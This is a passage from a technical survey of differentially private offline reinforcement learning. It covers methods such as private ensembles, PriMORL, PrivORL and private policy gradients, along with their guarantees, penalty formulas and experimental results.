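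Brown and colleagues proved for linear regression that well-separated checkpoints are almost as good as independent runs. But the proof requires roughly equal amounts of data in every direction, and a cautious policy needs a measure of uncertainty because its data are spread unevenly. In the two-weight illustration, we can compare five checkpoints, taken 50 steps apart at the end of a 1,000-step run, with separate members that have the same noise per step.

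| Weight | Variance between separate members | Variance between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, plentiful data | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| w₂, one record in a hundred | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| w₂, no data | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The data pull w₁ back so strongly that its value at each checkpoint is almost independent of its value at the one before. But w₂ barely moves in 50 steps, so its values at different checkpoints are similar, and their disagreement can't be used to tell little data from none. The checkpoints also share one random initialization. Using them takes little compute, but their disagreement measures uncertainty accurately where the policy depends on it least.

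Averaging the weights of several checkpoints doesn't reduce the privacy loss either. According to *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026), under the usual accounting the average has no stronger a guarantee than its least private checkpoint, which is normally the last one.

### Members trained on disjoint data

Another option is to train each member on a separate part of the records. Each record then affects only one member, so every member can use the full ε without raising the total. But each member has fewer records, and the noise variance in the formula is inversely proportional to n². With five members, each member's noise variance is therefore 25 times that of a single model trained on everything, compared with five times when every member trains on all the records and the budget is split between them.

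In return, the members' disagreement includes some of the sampling error that it would miss if they shared a dataset. If only five of 500 records have a nonzero x₂, about a third of the members will have no such record and the rest will have different ones, so disagreement about w₂ will partly reflect how few such records there are.

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) examines a version that trains ordinary members on disjoint subsets of the data, keeps them secret, and adds noise only to their combined vote on each question. One record can change at most one vote, so if there are many members, a little noise hides its effect. The noise protects only the answers, and each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. A doctor may ask a few hundred questions, but training a policy inside an environment model takes far more. RWM-U, the walking-robot system described earlier, needs about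 400,000 predictions for a single round.

### Setting the privacy noise by disagreement

If all the members give the same answer, that answer reveals little about any one record. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses this to decide how much noise to add to a language model's output. Earlier methods, such as PATE, already used less of the privacy budget when members trained on disjoint data agreed on an answer.

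Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani started with GPT-2-small, a small public language model, and a private collection of 2,064 records, mostly encyclopaedia articles. They drew 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trained a small add-on to the public model on each subset. One add-on, chosen at random, is the real one, and its identity is the secret to be protected. For each token (a word or part of a word), the public model lists 200 candidates and every add-on votes for one. The program adds noise to the real add-on's vote, in proportion to the variance of all the votes, and outputs the winning token. If all the add-ons vote for the same token, the variance is zero, so the program adds no noise.

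The guarantee limits how well anyone can guess whether a given record was in the real subset. Without seeing any text, a guess is right half the time. If each token may reveal at most b units of information about the secret, then after T tokens the chance of a right guess is at most

½ + √(bT/2)

With b = 2⁻³², the limit is 51.08 per cent after a million tokens. At this setting, a single dissenting vote out of 128 produces noise with a variance of over 30 million, while the votes themselves are only 0 or 1, so the choice between the two tokens is random. The method works only because the add-ons are unanimous about most tokens. It kept at least 74 per cent of the improvement from training on the private text.

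PMixED, an earlier method that also protects the output, has to divide a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens. Under the same limits on guessing, PMixED kept at most 56 per cent of the possible improvement, and between 1 and 3 per cent after a million tokens, while the new method kept 98 per cent throughout.

The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy in that it assumes the real subset was chosen at random from the 128, whereas differential privacy holds for every possible dataset. The guarantee also doesn't protect a person whose information the model repeats. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted 16 artificial records and made some add-ons memorise one. At a setting where the output gave no detectable clue to whether the real add-on had memorised the planted text, the system still produced that text, about equally often whether the real add-on had memorised it or not.

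## Reinforcement learning experiments with a private ensemble

A policy that learns from private recordings can make mistakes because the recordings are incomplete or because clipping and noise distorted their contents. In small environments, where a program can count how often each action occurs, a penalty can account for both problems. For neural networks, researchers have so far reused the penalties designed for ordinary ensembles.

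### Private pessimistic value iteration

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) combines pessimistic value iteration with trajectory-level privacy. In its main example, each patient's course of treatment is one episode of H steps. The first of its two algorithms assumes finitely many states and actions and a known reward function.

The algorithm uses only two kinds of count from the data, the number of patients who received treatment a in state s at each step and the number of those patients who then moved to each next state s′. Replacing one patient's record changes at most 2H counts of each kind, so adding moderate noise to every count can hide the patient. The noise has variance 2H/ρ, where ρ is the measure of privacy loss that Brown and colleagues use. Because the noisy counts may not add up, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest consistent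 ones.

Let ñ be the resulting count for a state and action, and let E be a number that the noise almost certainly doesn't exceed. The penalty is

Γ = √2 · √(Vι / (ñ − E)) + 16 · SHEι / ñ

Here V is the variance of the next state's estimated value, S is the number of states, and ι grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. The first term is the usual penalty for having few observations, except that it uses ñ − E, a deliberately low estimate of the real count. The second term is needed only because of the privacy noise. If ñ is below E, real visits can't be distinguished from noise, so the program sets the penalty higher than any possible return.

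Qiao and Wang proved that the gap in performance between the learned policy and the best one is about the same as without privacy, plus an extra term proportional to E/n, where n is the number of episodes. The main part of the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so they conclude that the loss from privacy becomes negligible in large datasets.

However, the dataset may have to be enormous. With 5 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, and ρ = 0.1 (ε = 2.45 with δ = 10⁻⁶), E is about 134. If an action has occurred a million times at a given step and V is 4, the first term is 0.008 and the second is 0.89, so privacy accounts for 99 per cent of the penalty. The two terms become equal only after about 12 billion occurrences. The constants come from a worst-case proof. Anyone using the algorithm would probably choose smaller ones, but the guarantee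 would then no longer apply.

The simulations in the paper test the second algorithm, which is for linear environments. It adds noise to the sums used in regression and increases the penalty by a fixed amount to allow for this noise. On an artificial task with two states, 100 actions and up to 1,000 episodes, the private algorithm did slightly worse than the same method without privacy, and the gap closed as the data grew. In most cases it beat the non-private method of Jin and colleagues, because it gives less weight to observations with noisy outcomes.

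### Records that show only one side

*Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Cong, Gan and colleagues, 2026) extended the count-based algorithm to continuous quantities and systematically missing data. If a shop stocks 50 loaves and sells them all, its records don't show whether 51 or 90 customers wanted one. The shop can work out what it would have earned with a smaller order, but not with a larger one.

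The POOL method treats the stock levels and orders as one vector and divides the possible vectors into zones by length. It estimates values at a few points in each zone, using the private counts and the penalty from Qiao and Wang, and interpolates between them. Beyond the range the records cover, it uses the value at the boundary. This is less cautious than the original algorithm, which gives the maximum penalty to anything it can't count.

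Cong and colleagues tested POOL on simulated inventory problems and on the sales records of one shop from a German chain. At every privacy level they tried, from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 40, POOL came closer to the non-private method's costs than adding noise to the data or to the result did.

The theory is harder to apply. It assumes that the reward changes no faster than the length of the vector. The paper calls this a mild condition, but it requires any two vectors of the same length to have exactly the same reward. A shop with a stock of 0.6 that orders 0.8 would have to earn as much as one with a stock of 0.8 that orders 0.6, since both vectors have length 1. The bound on the loss also includes a term for the unobserved region that doesn't shrink with more data.

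### PriMORL: one private ensemble

Counting doesn't work for a robot, which almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained an ensemble of environment models privately and used it with MOPO's penalised reward. Their method, PriMORL, adapts a procedure from federated learning, in which many phones each train a copy of a network on their own data and send back the change. In PriMORL, each recorded episode takes the place of a phone:

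1. Select each of the K recorded episodes with a small probability q.
2. For each selected episode, copy the current ensemble and train all N members on that episode alone.
3. Measure how far each member's weights moved. If the distance is more than C/√N, shrink the change to that length.
4. Add up the changes from all selected episodes and divide by qK, the expected number of selected episodes.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC/(qK) to each weight's average change, and update the ensemble.

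The multiplier z sets how strict the privacy is. Clipping applies to the change from a whole episode, so a patient with 1,000 recorded steps has no more influence than the limit allows.

The limit C/√N treats the ensemble as one large network. With N = 5, one episode can change each member by at most C/√5, or about 0.45C. The length of the combined change is the square root of the sum of the squares, so it is at most √(5 × 0.2C²) = C. A given ε therefore requires the same noise as it would for a single network.

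The noise on each weight is the same as before, but each member's largest possible change is less than half as large, so the ratio of signal to noise falls by a factor of √5 for changes that reach the limit. Splitting the privacy budget between five separately trained members, with ε/√5 for each, gives the same ratio. Joint clipping improves only on cruder accounting that gives each member ε/5.

The noise is also large compared with the signal. With q = 0.001 and 30,000 episodes, about 30 episodes contribute to each update. If z = 0.38, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.013C. In a member with 10,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1.27C, while the average change can't be longer than 0.45C, even if all the episodes change the weights in the same direction. Training still works because the signal builds up over thousands of updates while much of the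 noise cancels out. But adding members weakens the signal in each, so more of their disagreement comes from the noise.

### Why the penalty costs no extra privacy

Once the ensemble is private, anything computed only from it is private too, including the members' predictions, the differences between them, the penalty, and the policy trained on the penalised reward. The program can query the members millions of times without increasing ε.

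The rule holds only if policy training never uses the recordings directly. MOPO breaks this condition because it starts its rollouts from recorded states and includes 5 per cent recorded steps in each training batch. PriMORL trains the policy only on simulated steps and assumes that the distribution of starting states is known. A hospital would have to get these starting states from somewhere other than its private records, or use part of the privacy budget on them.

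Leaving out the recorded steps also removes a safeguard, because PriMORL's policy then depends entirely on a model that clipping and noise have probably made worse.

### A bound on the error in value

Rio and colleagues used the simulation lemma to bound how far the predicted return can be from the true one. The bound has one term for the model's error and one for how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the model term is proportional to

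without privacy: γ/(1 − γ)² · 1/√n

with privacy: γ/(1 − γ)² · d^(1/4) / √(nε)

where n is the number of recorded steps and d is the number of dimensions in which training adds noise, which for a neural network is its number of weights. Moving from ε = 10 to ε = 1 requires ten times as much data to keep the private term the same. A network with 16 times as many weights doubles it.

These formulas are a rough guide at best. The proof assumes a convex loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes that gradients never need clipping, so the bound leaves out the bias that clipping causes. Finally, it analyses ordinary noisy gradient descent instead of PriMORL's training on whole episodes.

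The second term depends on the uncertainty penalty. In the main text, Rio and colleagues expect private training to push the policy further from the recorded behaviour. In the proof, however, they assume that it doesn't, because they expect the penalty to keep the policy in regions the data cover. So the bound assumes that the members of a private ensemble still disagree where data are missing.

### Results on four control tasks

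The main experiments use three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the program swings a rod upright and holds it there. In Cartpole-Balance it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and in Cartpole-Swingup it first has to swing the pole up. The table shows returns on a scale from 0 to 1,000, averaged over at least five training runs.

| Task | MOPO | PriMORL without noise | PriMORL, weaker privacy | PriMORL, stronger privacy |
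|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 796 | 810 | 817 (ε = 22.3) | 779 (ε = 5.1) |
| Cartpole-Balance | 976 | 948 | 816 (ε = 85.0) | 758 (ε = 8.2) |
| Cartpole-Swingup | 805 | 774 | 772 (ε = 94.2) | 698 (ε = 17.0) |

With the stronger privacy setting, PriMORL keeps 97.9 per cent of MOPO's return on Pendulum, 77.7 per cent on Balance and 86.8 per cent on Swingup. The drop on Pendulum is well within the variation between runs. On Balance, the private result has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 187, compared with 27 for MOPO, so a user who can train only one private policy may get one much worse than the average. The percentages of MOPO's return probably overstate how much skill PriMORL keeps because, unlike D4RL scores, they don't subtract the return of a random policy.

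HalfCheetah was much harder. Its networks are larger, and Rio and colleagues used an existing D4RL dataset with only 2,003 episodes.

| Training on HalfCheetah | Average return |
|---|---|
| MOPO | 10,931 |
| Whole episodes, no clipping or noise | 7,062 |
| With clipping, no noise | 8,792 |
| With clipping, z = 0.0001 | 9,729 |
| With clipping, z = 0.001 | 3,697 |

Most of these averages are uncertain by about 2,000, so the apparent benefits of clipping and of very small noise may be due to chance, but the drop at z = 0.001 is too large to be. On the Cartpole tasks, policies remained usable with z between 0.25 and 0.45, hundreds of times higher, though even these values gave only a weak privacy guarantee. No setting on HalfCheetah gave both a usable policy and a meaningful ε. HalfCheetah has both larger networks and less data, so the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

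### The price in data and the strength of the guarantee

Rio and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes for each of the three easier tasks. For the Cartpole tasks, this amounts to 30 million steps. The existing public dataset for Swingup has 40 episodes, and most offline benchmarks have between a few dozen and a few thousand.

Private training benefits from large datasets in a way that ordinary training doesn't. With ten times as many episodes and the same q, each update averages over ten times as many changes, and the noise on the average falls to a tenth at the same ε. If the program instead selects the same number of episodes as before, the noise stays the same, but each episode takes part in a tenth as many updates, so ε falls. Rio and colleagues estimate that a strong guarantee (ε below 1) would require datasets several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

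The privacy guarantees achieved are weak. Even ε = 5.1 allows a test that is almost always right about whether an episode was in the training data. The paper argues that this is a worst case, in which an attacker sees every update during training and only has to decide whether one known episode was in the data. A real attacker might see only the finished policy. This is reasonable, but the paper leaves tests with actual attacks to future work, and it cites an earlier attack that used a policy to identify its training episodes with high accuracy.

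The reported ε also leaves out some of the privacy loss. To choose C, the researchers trained without noise and lowered the limit until performance suffered. To choose the strongest privacy setting for the Cartpole tasks, they raised z until the policy became unacceptably bad. These trials all used the private data, but the researchers acknowledge that ε doesn't account for them. They also decided when to stop training by checking the model on 1 per cent of the episodes, which they treated as public. Because training runs differed in length, they calculated ε from the average number of updates, so it is too low for runs that were longer than average.

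### An assumption about the penalty

PriMORL uses two of the standard penalty formulas, the largest predicted noise for Swingup and the largest pairwise difference for the other two easy tasks. Rio and colleagues compared the two formulas on the same private models and found that neither was consistently better, although the choice affected the return on individual tasks. They also tried different values of λ, because a private model is less accurate. A moderate increase in λ improved the policy, but a large one made it worse.

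They argue that both formulas should still work under privacy because private training mainly increases the model's error, and Lu and colleagues found that these penalties follow model error well. They had no measurement showing that either formula does. Lu and colleagues measured ordinary ensembles, which lack the shared errors that clipping causes and the disagreement that privacy noise adds. Clipping can also make the members predict too little noise.

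Raising λ can correct only some of these faults. Suppose that without privacy the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 for a familiar action and 0.5 for an untried one. If privacy noise adds a variance of 0.25 to both, the standard deviations become 0.51 and 0.71. The difference between the penalties falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and doubling λ restores it. But Kulynych and colleagues found that the effect of privacy noise varies greatly between inputs. If the noise instead adds a variance of 0.49 for the familiar action and 0.04 for the untried one, the standard deviations become 0.71 and 0.54. The familiar action then has the larger penalty, and raising λ increases the difference.

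The returns in the tables don't show whether this happens, because every variant uses a penalty and there is no run without one to compare against. The agent might do well on Pendulum at ε = 5.1 because the ensemble's disagreement still rises with the model's error, or because the private model is accurate enough that the penalty hardly matters.

### The missing test

A version of the experiment by Lu and colleagues still needs to be run at several levels of privacy. The tasks used by Rio and colleagues would suit it, because they are simulated and so the true next state is available for any state and action. A suitable test would train ensembles on the same recordings with ε at, say, 1, 5, 20 and 100, plus one ensemble with clipping but no noise and one with neither. Each setting would need several runs, because the results of private training vary so much from run to run.

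The next step would be to collect states and actions from three sources: recorded episodes held out of training, rollouts of policies trained without a penalty, and rollouts of policies trained with one. The last source, which Lu and colleagues left out, matters most. The test would compare the penalty for each state and action with the distance between the predicted and true next states, separately for each step of a rollout.

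The rank correlation between penalty and error and the ratio of their sizes are both of interest at each ε. Changing λ can correct the size of the penalties but not their order. If the rank correlation stays high as ε falls, that would support keeping the old formulas and raising λ. If the correlation also falls, private ensembles would need a different penalty.

The ensemble with clipping but no noise would help find the cause. If its correlation is already low, the members probably share a bias, and more data or weaker noise would not help much. If the correlation falls only when training adds noise, a larger dataset might restore it. The ambiguity decomposition is a further check because it splits the members' average error into the part that appears as disagreement and the part they share.

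Such a test can't be run on a hospital's private records, where the outcome of an untried treatment is unknown. Running it on other data could still show whether the method deserves any trust on those records. Rio and colleagues report no comparison of the penalty with the true error at any ε.

### Private synthetic recordings

One can also make the dataset private instead of the environment model. In *PrivORL*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic records in many small steps. They train it first on public recordings of similar tasks, such as other mazes, and then on the private recordings with DP-SGD. Any offline method can learn from the diffusion model's artificial records without further privacy loss.

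During the public stage, the program also replaces 30 per cent of each training batch with artificial records that look unusual. To find them, it trains one network to match the output of a fixed random network on the records generated so far. A poor match means that the record is unlike the earlier ones. On the smallest maze, leaving out this step lowered the average return by 16 per cent, and leaving out the whole public stage lowered it by 26 per cent. Public data alone were not enough, since policies trained without the private stage scored below 8 on all three mazes.

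Gong and colleagues tested three offline methods on the artificial data. EDAC uses an ensemble of value functions, while IQL and TD3+BC don't depend on a large ensemble. The table shows the average normalised scores on three mazes, calculated from their results. The private version protects either single steps or whole episodes.

| Method | Real data | Steps, ε = 10 | Steps, ε = 1 | Episodes, ε = 10 | Episodes, ε = 1 |
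|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 78 | 65 | 53 | 39 | 33 |
| IQL | 83 | 81 | 61 | 46 | 25 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 62 | 42 | 41 | 33 |

Protecting whole episodes reduces performance far more than protecting single steps, and only the columns for episodes are comparable with PriMORL's guarantee. Step-level protection is much weaker for a patient with a hundred recorded steps, because her steps together reveal more than any one of them. The ensemble method's performance doesn't drop consistently more or less than that of the other two. On a simulated kitchen task, EDAC scored only 10 with real data and 0 with artificial episodes.

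An attack designed to identify private records from the diffusion model did about as well as random guessing, even at ε = 10. This result is consistent with the argument that ε can overstate the practical risk, though the attack targeted the version that protects single steps.

This approach suits an ensemble because EDAC's members train on the artificial records without clipping or noise. Privacy noise therefore doesn't directly make them disagree, and adding members doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But their disagreement now reflects how well the artificial records cover a situation. If the diffusion model produces many records of a robot passing through a wall, all the members learn that the wall is open. Researchers can also generate as much artificial data as they like. Generating ten million steps instead of one million would probably make the members agree more closely, even though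 the extra steps add no information about the real maze.

To detect errors in the artificial data, one could train several diffusion models and compare policies or value functions across them. But each diffusion model would use the private recordings, so training several would again increase the privacy loss.

### Private policy gradients

A third approach avoids learned environments. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, consider a system that serves a stream of users and learns from their responses. The system updates its policy directly, using a gradient that points in the direction that would have increased the users' rewards. Each update clips this gradient to a maximum length S and adds noise, much as DP-SGD does.

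The system uses each person's episode for one update and then discards it. The privacy loss therefore doesn't add up over thousands of updates, unlike in PriMORL, where the same episode can contribute many times. If each person appears only once and every update is (ε, δ)-private, the whole training process is also (ε, δ)-private.

Clipping also automatically provides a trust region, which is a limit on how much the policy may change in one update. Policy gradient methods often use such a limit because a large change can ruin the policy. But the noise changes the policy too. If clipping limits the gradient to length S, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5S, and the policy has 10,000 weights, then the noise vector is about 50 times as long as the longest clipped gradient. The paper therefore chooses S so that the gradient and the noise together are likely to stay inside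 the trust region. It reports only a limited loss of performance at realistic privacy levels.

This method has no environment model, so the policy has no model errors to exploit and no ensemble is needed to detect them. Instead, the method collects new data with every version of the policy. A recommendation service can do this, and the paper also mentions training language models on human feedback. It isn't an option for a hospital that has only past records, because each update would require treating new patients with a policy that is still learning.
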